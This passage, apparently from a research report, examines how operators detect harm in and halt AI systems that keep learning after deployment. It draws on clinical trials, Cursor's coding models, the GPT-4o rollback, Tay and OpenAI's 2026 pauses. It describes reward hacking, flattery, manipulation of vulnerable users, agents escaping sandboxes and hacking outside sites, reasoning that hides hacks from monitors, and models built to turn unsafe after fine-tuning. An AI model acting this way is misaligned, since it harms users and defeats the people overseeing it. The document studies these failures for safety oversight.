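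Oralytics saved the information behind each decision, the probability of sending a prompt, the random seed used for the draw, and the code version. With these records, researchers can rerun the algorithm and reproduce its choices. An operator investigating harm in any learning system would need similar records to establish which version acted and what data it had learned from.

The two duties can conflict. The 20% minimum keeps the algorithm collecting evidence about both options, which helps it correct early mistakes and helps researchers measure the effect of prompts. But a participant for whom prompts were useless would still receive an average of at least 28 over the 140 decisions. The harm from these extra phone messages is small, but it would not be if the treatment were a harmful drug.

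The definition also covers only faults that the algorithm causes or controls. This may explain why the 2026 paper presents the blank schedules as a green fault, one that mainly needed documentation, even though they left some participants with no prompts scheduled. Oralytics also lost the data of 7 of its 79 participants because an engineering fault caused the data to be saved incorrectly. Losing 9% of participants makes a trial's data less useful, which is part of the definition of a red fault, yet the team counted no red faults. Classifying faults by the component responsible helps engineers decide who should make the repair, but classifying them by their effect on people would be better for deciding whether to stop a system.

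### Working software and harmful learning

These trials are good evidence that planned fallbacks can keep a learning system running through ordinary software failures, but they did not test a statistical rule for stopping learning when it is harming people. Trella and colleagues define a yellow fault as a technological failure, such as malformed input, and exclude problems such as poor starting assumptions or a change in the population. Neither trial had a check for whether participants were brushing less or using more cannabis as the algorithm learned.

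The organizers of Oralytics registered it without a data monitoring committee of the kind that stopped the heart drug trials. That choice was reasonable for the risks involved, since the prompts were ordinary encouragement. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) found that MiWaves participants generally liked the timing and frequency of their prompts. Because so little was at stake, the trials could not show how a team would respond to serious harm or how many false alarms it would tolerate.

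MiWaves could have included a harm test with little extra work. The trial randomized each decision and scheduled two check-ins a day about cannabis use. Suppose people reported using cannabis at 50% of check-ins after no prompt and at 55% after a prompt. With equal numbers of check-ins in the two groups, a single test with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power would need about 3,400 check-ins in total, and the trial scheduled 7,320. Even with some check-ins missed, the test could still have detected the harm before the trial ended. It would measure only the immediate effect of a prompt, so it would miss harm that builds up over weeks and could not show whether the learned rule was worse than a fixed one.

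Determining whether the algorithm had learned anything useful required a separate analysis. After Oralytics ended, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, assuming that prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the results with what the real algorithm had learned.

The evidence that evening prompts helped was convincing for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. The algorithm's estimate of the benefit also rose during the trial for morning prompts to people in a similar situation who had received prompts more often, but the simulations produced much the same pattern by chance. An operator who looked only at the rising estimate could have mistaken a chance result for real progress. Similar simulations could help operators judge whether an apparent decline after an update is real.

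Both trials gave the learning algorithm to every participant, so neither had a control group. A follow-up Oralytics trial has one. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants and a trial period of January 2026 to September 2027. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the algorithm can now adjust the timing, frequency and content of prompts over 19 weeks, while the control group receives ordinary instruction and feedback on brushing.

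*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, 2026) describes an ongoing randomized oral health trial that also uses learned timing. The trial's preliminary results agree with earlier tests, in which learned timing improved coverage compared with fixed times based on what users had entered.

The control group in the follow-up Oralytics trial lets researchers compare harm between people who receive the coaching and people who don't. But the coached group gets both the app's messages and an algorithm that keeps learning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. To find out whether continued learning helps or harms, researchers would need a third group that receives the same coaching from a frozen version of the algorithm.

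## Field reports: commercial systems that learned in use or were halted

Oralytics and MiWaves made decisions for about 200 people. Cursor's coding models learn from hundreds of millions of requests a day, and the company has described their training in two posts on its website. Most other public evidence about commercial systems comes from failures, and the companies responsible wrote much of it.

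### Tab's two-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its expected score is

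0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model varies its suggestions at random, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The calculation works only on data from the version being updated, so Cursor has to release each version before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 versions a day.

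The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a version that lasts two hours receives about 33 million. With a million suggestions from each of two versions, Cursor could easily detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 30% to 29.7%. It would have to run the two versions at the same time, because programmers in different time zones use successive versions. But a programmer can accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw, and it would still count as a success.

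### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson and colleagues train it on real conversations because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction and can change all the model's weights. The tests before release include CursorBench, the company's own benchmark.

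The company reported these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Programmers would welcome all three changes. But the post gives no sample size, margin of error or test length, so outsiders can't judge how much of the improvement was chance. If learning continued during the test, the result also covers many versions instead of one. The training rewards users' reactions, so better reactions are only weak evidence about harms that users don't notice.

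Jackson and colleagues give a reason to prefer quick updates. Training on an older version's conversations makes the model more likely to take a behavior past the point where it helps. But an operator can also avoid old data by updating once a day, using only the current version's conversations. The system would learn more slowly, but reviewers would have a day instead of five hours to examine each version.

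### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Tab's simplified scores illustrate how this can happen. If Composer has a 10% chance of success on a hard task, an honest attempt has an expected score of −0.15, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Broken calls are left out of the training data, so training doesn't discourage them and their share grows. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed it. A monitor that used the same filtered examples would have missed the problem because the broken calls had been removed.

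The other habit was asking needless questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a reviewer could easily mistake one such question for good behavior. But the reward never penalized additional questions, and the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the rate.

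Changing the reward was the right fix in both cases because a rollback alone would have left the incentive in place. The post doesn't mention a freeze or a rollback, so users may have kept receiving the affected versions while engineers worked on the problem.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but easier to catch, because people trying to finish their work notice when the model cheats. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report. This is more convincing for code that doesn't run than for a fault that users enjoy. Complaints will also arrive later as tasks get longer. Composer now gets feedback within about an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours at a time. The company is also exploring versions for particular organizations, each of which would have fewer users to expose a fault.

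### The GPT-4o rollback

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more flattering, and many users seem to have enjoyed it. OpenAI trained the model in batches and had released five major updates in about a year, so this was continual fine-tuning. The new version used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers. This and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

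OpenAI had several warnings before the release. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that the update clearly went against the spec. Expert testers had also raised doubts, including about the change in tone and style.

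OpenAI overruled the testers and went ahead with the launch because of positive signals from users in the A/B test, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had rewarded, so it was likely to repeat the training's mistake. The testers' unease was more independent evidence. At the time, however, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

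The testers' unease alone did not justify canceling the release. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to 80% of harmful updates and 30% of harmless ones. An update they object to then has a 23% chance of being harmful, which is enough to justify a few days' delay to test for the problem they raised. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to updates that turn out well, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with real figures.

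The withdrawal took most of a week:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Saturday and Sunday | Staff watch early use and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem is clear |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt to soften the behavior |
| Monday, April 28 | The rollback begins and takes around 24 hours |
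| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes a fuller one |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, so users provided much of the evidence that the tests had missed. OpenAI said the rollback took a day because it needed to keep the service stable.

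Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as flattery and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It also planned a test for flattery and a trial phase that users could opt into. These changes address the mistake directly, but OpenAI did not say how strong testers' impressions must be to block a release, so staff under pressure to release an update could still decide that the next objection is too weak.

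### What Tay learned

Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot, is a common example of a system that users taught to misbehave. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on March 23, 2016. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours it was parroting users and then producing racially and politically charged messages of its own. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours of launch, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

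On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. On Friday Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized in a blog post (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

The evidence that Tay's weights changed during those hours is thin. Its website advertised that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it, but that could describe a memory feature. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's D3, states that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model but gives no technical evidence. Parroting doesn't require lasting learning, because a bot can repeat a phrase that is still in the current conversation.

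Engineers could fix Tay by blocking a repetition feature or deleting stored phrases, but if its weights had changed, they would need to restore an earlier checkpoint. Microsoft's response doesn't show which fix was needed, because withdrawing the whole bot would stop the messages in any of these cases. Tay is better evidence of how fast users can exploit a public chatbot than of what happens when one keeps training on their messages.

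### OpenAI's rules for pausing training

OpenAI paused internal training runs in 2026. The pauses show in some detail how a large company stops learning that is already under way. Because the models were not learning from the public, the pauses cannot show how well an operator detects harm in a system that learns while deployed.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. The agents had used an internal software service as a message board. That service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began its security response the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*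 (日本時事新聞, 2026).

OpenAI stopped its frontier models from generating output in research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could restart. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller runs.

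The August document also set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible default when a mistaken pause only delays research. But the first 30 minutes begin when the system detects the activity, so the target does not limit how long activity can continue undetected.

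Small detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing used to produce the monitored output. At that rate, monitoring all 1,000,000 of the imaginary assistant's daily interactions would take as much computing as answering another 200,000.

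This is practical for many systems, but its value depends on whether what the monitors read is reliable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

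### September 20, minute by minute

The new procedure was soon tested. On September 20, an agent was working on a research question in a training environment that was supposed to block internet access. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the agent used its built-in search tool and tried unsuccessfully to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used that gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

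TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. The alert easily met the August target, but the shutdown took about five times the 30 minutes that staff had to clear the alarm. Testing only whether a monitor raises alarms would miss this kind of failure.

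OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The public learned of the pause on September 25, and the company's products kept running throughout. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company also expected to pause again as AI develops.

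OpenAI said it would verify its fixes and carry out further adversarial testing before restarting. It blocked the gap at two independent layers, abandoned the training run that had produced the behavior, and planned a new one with more alignment training. 北京商报 reports that the reward in the original run already penalized such escapes. If that is right, restarting the same run with the same penalty would have been a poor way to remove the behavior. Starting a new run, however, discards everything useful the model had learned in the old one.

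### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report, explains how this works. The monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions.

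The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the software fails closed, meaning it refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, presents it as one of several layers of protection.

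Halting an agent in 35 seconds instead of two and a half hours is a great improvement when it is attacking another company's computers. The difference would matter much less for the imaginary assistant, which at 10,000 additional harms a day causes about four in 35 seconds and about 1,000 in two and a half hours. Detecting the rise takes about six days, during which the assistant causes about 60,000 additional harms, so its operator would gain far more from better measurement than from a faster shutdown.

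Control Room cuts off a model's output, which for a public assistant means withdrawing it from use. An operator of a learning product usually wants to freeze the model's learning or roll back an update instead. A freeze needs a switch that stops users' feedback from changing the weights, and a rollback needs an earlier checkpoint ready to serve everyone. Cursor's short release cycle suggests that Cursor could restore an old version quickly, whereas ChatGPT's rollback took a day.

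Failing closed, which means stopping the AI when its control system breaks, has a similar limit. The company loses some working time if this happens during research, but patients may lose care if it happens at a hospital that depends on an assistant.

### Signals, delays and conditions for resuming

The table compares the cases. The company that built the system made the decision in every one of them.

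| Case | Signal | Delay | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer's needless questions | Falling editing rate | Not published | Changed the reward | None, as no halt was reported |
| Tay, 2016 | Offensive public messages | Under 24 hours from launch to withdrawal | Withdrawal | Confidence in anticipating malicious users |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Early use and user feedback | About three days to the first fix, five to a full rollback | New system prompt, then rollback | Behavior checks before later releases |
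| OpenAI, July 2026 | Found after an internal service failed | A week to learn of the breach | Halted risky jobs, then a two-week training pause | Stronger security, checked job by job |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automatic monitor | 15 minutes to an alert, over 2.5 hours to a stop | Ended the run and paused others | Verified fixes and adversarial tests |

None of these companies described a statistical stopping boundary. This hardly matters for the escapes, because one confirmed breach justifies a halt. A boundary would have been useful for Composer's editing rate, because the rate changed gradually. It would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which nobody was measuring.

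The conditions for resuming are weaker than the reasons for stopping. Outsiders cannot check "confidence", and executives who want to restart may reach it sooner than others would. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company said it was still working towards a full safety case, which is a rigorous argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

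An operator can set a more exact condition for resuming learning if it can count the harm. The imaginary assistant's operator could agree in advance to resume only if reviewers find no more than 10 harms in 1,000 new cases from the repaired, frozen version. A version that causes harm in 2% of cases would pass about 1% of the time, one at 1% would pass 58% of the time, and one at 0.5% would pass about 99% of the time. The operator could change these numbers to suit the danger, but not after seeing the results.

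Companies can also reach opposite decisions in similar circumstances. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its existing safeguards held. According to 北京商报, Anthropic had frozen the configuration of some training environments and paused nonessential training by late September. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had escaped. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

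### Halts that never became public

Company accounts tend to leave out the numbers needed to judge a monitoring system. Cursor does not report how many candidate versions failed its tests or how long users experienced each reward hack. OpenAI's two explanations of the GPT-4o rollback do not give the number of people who received the update, although ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention that expert testers had felt something was wrong, which OpenAI disclosed three days later.

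Some incidents take much longer to become public. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an incident that the company did not disclose while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September.

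Successful early halts are even less likely to become news. If a monitor catches a bad update in its first hour and engineers restore the old version, users may never notice, and the company has little reason to announce it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is a partial exception. It reports that the company paused its staff's access to a model after limited use exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests based on those failures.

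Suppose a company releases 100 harmful updates. Its monitors catch 60, which engineers quietly reverse, users expose another 10, and nobody notices the remaining 30. The public record would contain only the 10 that users exposed, all of them monitoring failures, even though the monitors caught most of the harmful updates. It would omit the 30 that continued to cause harm. Published cases also leave out needless halts, so they cannot be used to estimate either a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

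OpenAI's newer disclosure policy should reduce this bias somewhat. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication, and that the company investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. But the company still decides what to publish, and a routine rollback that worked may not count as an incident. To estimate how reliable these systems are, outsiders would need a record of every halt, including false alarms, and the number of updates the company released.

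## Laboratory experiments: what a test before an update says about behavior after it

Companies' accounts of their own failures leave out most of the updates that went well. In a laboratory, researchers can test a model, train it further, test it again and report every result. These experiments can show whether passing a test before an update is good evidence of how the model will behave afterwards, though they can't show how often deployed systems go wrong.

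### Safety lost in ordinary fine-tuning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests stores that behavior in its weights. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the same weights hold the model's skills, and that nothing protects the refusal behavior when later training changes those weights.

In a 2024 paper, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies. In 2025, Xie and colleagues found that ten harmless examples could also remove safeguards if the model learned them too closely, and Guan and colleagues got a similar result by picking out unusual harmless examples. Hu and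 colleagues showed that information developers had removed from a model could return after training on related material.

Most of these researchers were looking for data and methods that break safety, so their results are weak evidence about a typical update. The two unmodified models that Bakman and colleagues used for comparison are more useful. Each took a single training step on harmless examples. Llama 3.2 3B gave about as many safe answers after the step as before. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 2.6% of the 1,960 harmful questions in HarmfulQA before training and to 5.1% after a step on school mathematics problems.

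Bakman and colleagues call both models stable, which is fair compared with the failures they construct later. But Mistral's unsafe answers roughly doubled, and with so many questions, chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose 1,000 of the imaginary assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests were as dangerous as the test questions. The same increase would add about 25 harmful answers a day, and a random sample of 100 interactions would almost never include one. An operator will learn more about how each new version handles rare, dangerous requests by asking it a fixed set of harmful questions.

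Betley and colleagues also found that training on one narrow kind of misbehavior can cause misbehavior in other areas. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a test of this with reward hacking. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, and the researchers chose bad training data on purpose. Even so, the result is a reason to fix faults like Composer's broken tool calls before many updates have reinforced them.

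### Identical answers, different reactions to training

Bakman and colleagues prove that asking a model questions and reading its answers before release is not enough to tell whether it will stay safe through later training.

The proof starts from a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give, such as a request for help building a bomb and instructions that work. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It is robust to a set of training data if it still gives none after one training step of any size on that data. The theorem shows that static alignment doesn't imply robustness, and that even unlimited questioning of the model can't establish robustness. This holds for any network that meets some mild conditions, any list and any training data, including harmless data.

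Two models can give exactly the same answers and still react differently to training. A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose model A has weights of 1 and 1, and model B has weights of 10 and 0.1. Both return their input unchanged. If we then train each for one step to return 1.1 when the input is 1, each weight changes by the step size (0.1) times the error (0.1) times the other weight.

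| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Model B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

Before the training step, models A and B would have given identical answers to any question, but training on the same data moved A slightly towards its target and B far past it.

In a large network, each weight in this example becomes a matrix, a table of many weights. If W₁ and W₂ are the last two matrices and M is any matrix with an inverse, then

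W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

M cancels out, so it doesn't affect the model's answers, but it does affect what a training step changes. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose M so that one step on given data makes the model produce a chosen forbidden answer. In a shorter version of the paper, they say that a single step can release up to h − 1 forbidden answers, where h is the number of units in the layer between the two matrices, so larger models can hide more of them.

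### Models built to fail after one step

To test the idea on language models, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral to behave well before any further training but badly after a single training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They then repeated the step with other data. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training step | Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct trivia answers | Recovery of "forgotten" facts (0 to 1) |
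|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 55% | 0 |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 9% | 6% | 1 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9% | 8% | 1 |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 22% | 53% | 1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 92% | 55% | 0 |

The trivia column measures honesty, because the researchers trained the model to give deliberately wrong answers after the step. In the last column, invented authors stand in for private people whose details the model was supposed to have forgotten.

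The researchers built the models to fail, so the experiment shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether ordinary training ever produces such a model. The effect mostly disappeared when the training step used mathematics problems, and the researchers could not produce it at all with a step a tenth of the size. But their shorter paper reports that the failure can last through hundreds of update steps. A saboteur could use the method to publish a model that passes every test and becomes harmful when someone fine-tunes it.

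The theorem means that an operator can't certify a model's lasting safety from its answers to questions alone, but the operator can still test each new version. The altered Llama gave unsafe answers to 91% of harmful requests after the update, so even a short test at an approval gate would have exposed it. That test has to follow the real update, because a trial update on mathematics problems would have missed nearly all of the damage.

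Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance, proposes drift bounds, which would require a learning model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Distance between weights would be a poor measure. In the small example, models A and B behave identically despite having very different weights, yet moving one of B's weights by 0.1 doubles its output. A useful bound would have to limit changes in behavior, so the operator would still have to test each version.

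### Training on users' approval

Online learning usually rewards whatever pleases users. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the effects of this by training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

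The experiment is weak evidence about how fast a real assistant would learn this, because simulated users are simpler than people, but it is better evidence about what an operator would see. Satisfaction scores would rise, because the targeted users are pleased. If those users used the assistant as often as everyone else, its daily sample of 100 conversations would include two of theirs on average, and none on 13% of days. A reviewer who read one would also have to recognize flattery or bad advice that the user had welcomed. An operator therefore needs to sample more heavily from groups it has reason to think vulnerable, as it would for any harm confined to a small part of the traffic.

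Williams, Carroll and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by mixing in safety training or by having another model filter out bad answers during training. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation.

Oxford AIGI describes how a similar result could arise without anyone attacking the model or training it on harmful material. A hypothetical coding assistant refuses a request, and the user replies that the work is for a legitimate security test. Most people who reply this way are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in to this reply, even when it comes from an attacker. Earlier tests of its refusals then no longer describe its behavior.

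### How a monitor can spoil its own signal

When a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, a model can score better either by stopping the bad behavior or by no longer showing the signs the monitor looks for. Google disclosed an accidental example alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer.

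*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, which did not contribute to any released model, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

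If the run had begun with 100 hacks and the number had risen by the same 26%, the model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end.

| What the operator counts | Apparent change in hacking |
|---|---|
| Suspicious words in the reasoning | 61% fewer |
| Hacks the model mentions | 10% fewer |
| All hacks | 26% more |

An operator who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that training was working, even as unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. The grader also became less sensitive in the earlier example of measured harm rates, but here the training itself caused the decline.

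Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That avoids direct training pressure on the reasoning, but a weaker pressure remains whenever people use a monitor to choose between versions. If an operator trains 20 candidates and releases the one with the fewest alarms, that candidate may be the safest or just the best at avoiding the monitor. An operator can't avoid this entirely, because a monitor has to affect decisions to protect anybody. But it can keep a second monitor out of training and routine releases, use it only for occasional checks, and eventually replace it, as it would a test set that had been used too often.

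Monitors also depend on model behaviors that nobody has promised to preserve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased models for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Outsiders didn't know this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

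### Models that suspect a test

Oxford AIGI suggests that a model that keeps learning could come to recognize evaluations by their formal questions, systematic probing or typical phrasing, and become more cautious in them than in ordinary use.

Tests can understate harm if a model is more careful when it suspects a test and suspects one much more often during tests than in ordinary use. Suppose a model causes harm in 0.5% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 3% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 95% of tests and 5% of real conversations, the harm rate will be about 0.6% in tests and 2.9% in real conversations. A model that suspects a test everywhere may be equally careful everywhere, and then its test results would be accurate.

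Online learning could widen this gap. Oxford AIGI points out that if evaluators test a learning model repeatedly, the test conversations can become part of its training data, and the model may learn to pass evaluations instead of to be safe. An operator can easily exclude its own tests from the training data, but not tests that an outside evaluator runs unannounced from an ordinary account.

The imaginary assistant's reviewers avoid much of the problem by grading real conversations, in which the model is responding to users rather than to a test. But an operator still needs test questions for dangerous requests that seldom appear in those conversations.

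### Testing a path instead of a version

If an operator can learn little about the next version of a system from testing the current one, the operator could test the process that turns one version into another. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluation should follow a system's behavioral trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change as it learns. They propose two tools.

The first is a sandbox, a closed environment in which a copy of the system learns from a long series of simulated interactions. Evaluators can write these interactions themselves, use programs that imitate users and react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its next task. At intervals they pause the learning and run a full set of tests, so they can see when a change began as well as how the system behaved at the end. They can repeat this with a simulated attacker to see how easily someone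 could make a safe system unsafe.

The second tool is a predictive monitor, trained on the sandbox runs to forecast how a deployed system will behave some time ahead, given its current state and likely interactions. The forecast should include an estimate of its uncertainty, to warn the operator when the system's behavior becomes hard to predict.

One obstacle that Pacchiardi and colleagues take from the study of dynamical systems is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. If each nightly update enlarged the difference between two copies of a system by 10%, the difference would be about 17 times as large after a month. If each update shrank it by 10%, about 4% would remain. They therefore recommend designing update rules that shrink differences.

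The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are stable patterns of behavior that different paths lead to. The sandbox runs might all settle into one pattern while the deployed system settles into another. If 1% of paths lead to a harmful pattern, 100 independent sandbox runs would miss it 37% of the time. No number of good runs can therefore rule out a harmful pattern, although one bad run is enough to prove that it exists.

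By the rule of three, an operator needs about 60 simulated runs without a failure to show that fewer than 5% of paths go wrong. If each run covers 30 nightly updates and each update uses 10,000 conversations, the test requires 18 million simulated conversations. The result would still depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones, including in how they react to an assistant that has started to change.

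Researchers test simpler online learners thoroughly after every learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user, because there would be too many versions and too many tasks. Their objection is weaker for an assistant with one shared set of weights that is updated once a night. Its operator can test every version on the most dangerous tasks and use sandbox runs to look for slow changes that no single comparison would reveal.

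### The drift hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a more pessimistic idea, the alignment drift hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment, as long as their measurements are fixed and unreliable.

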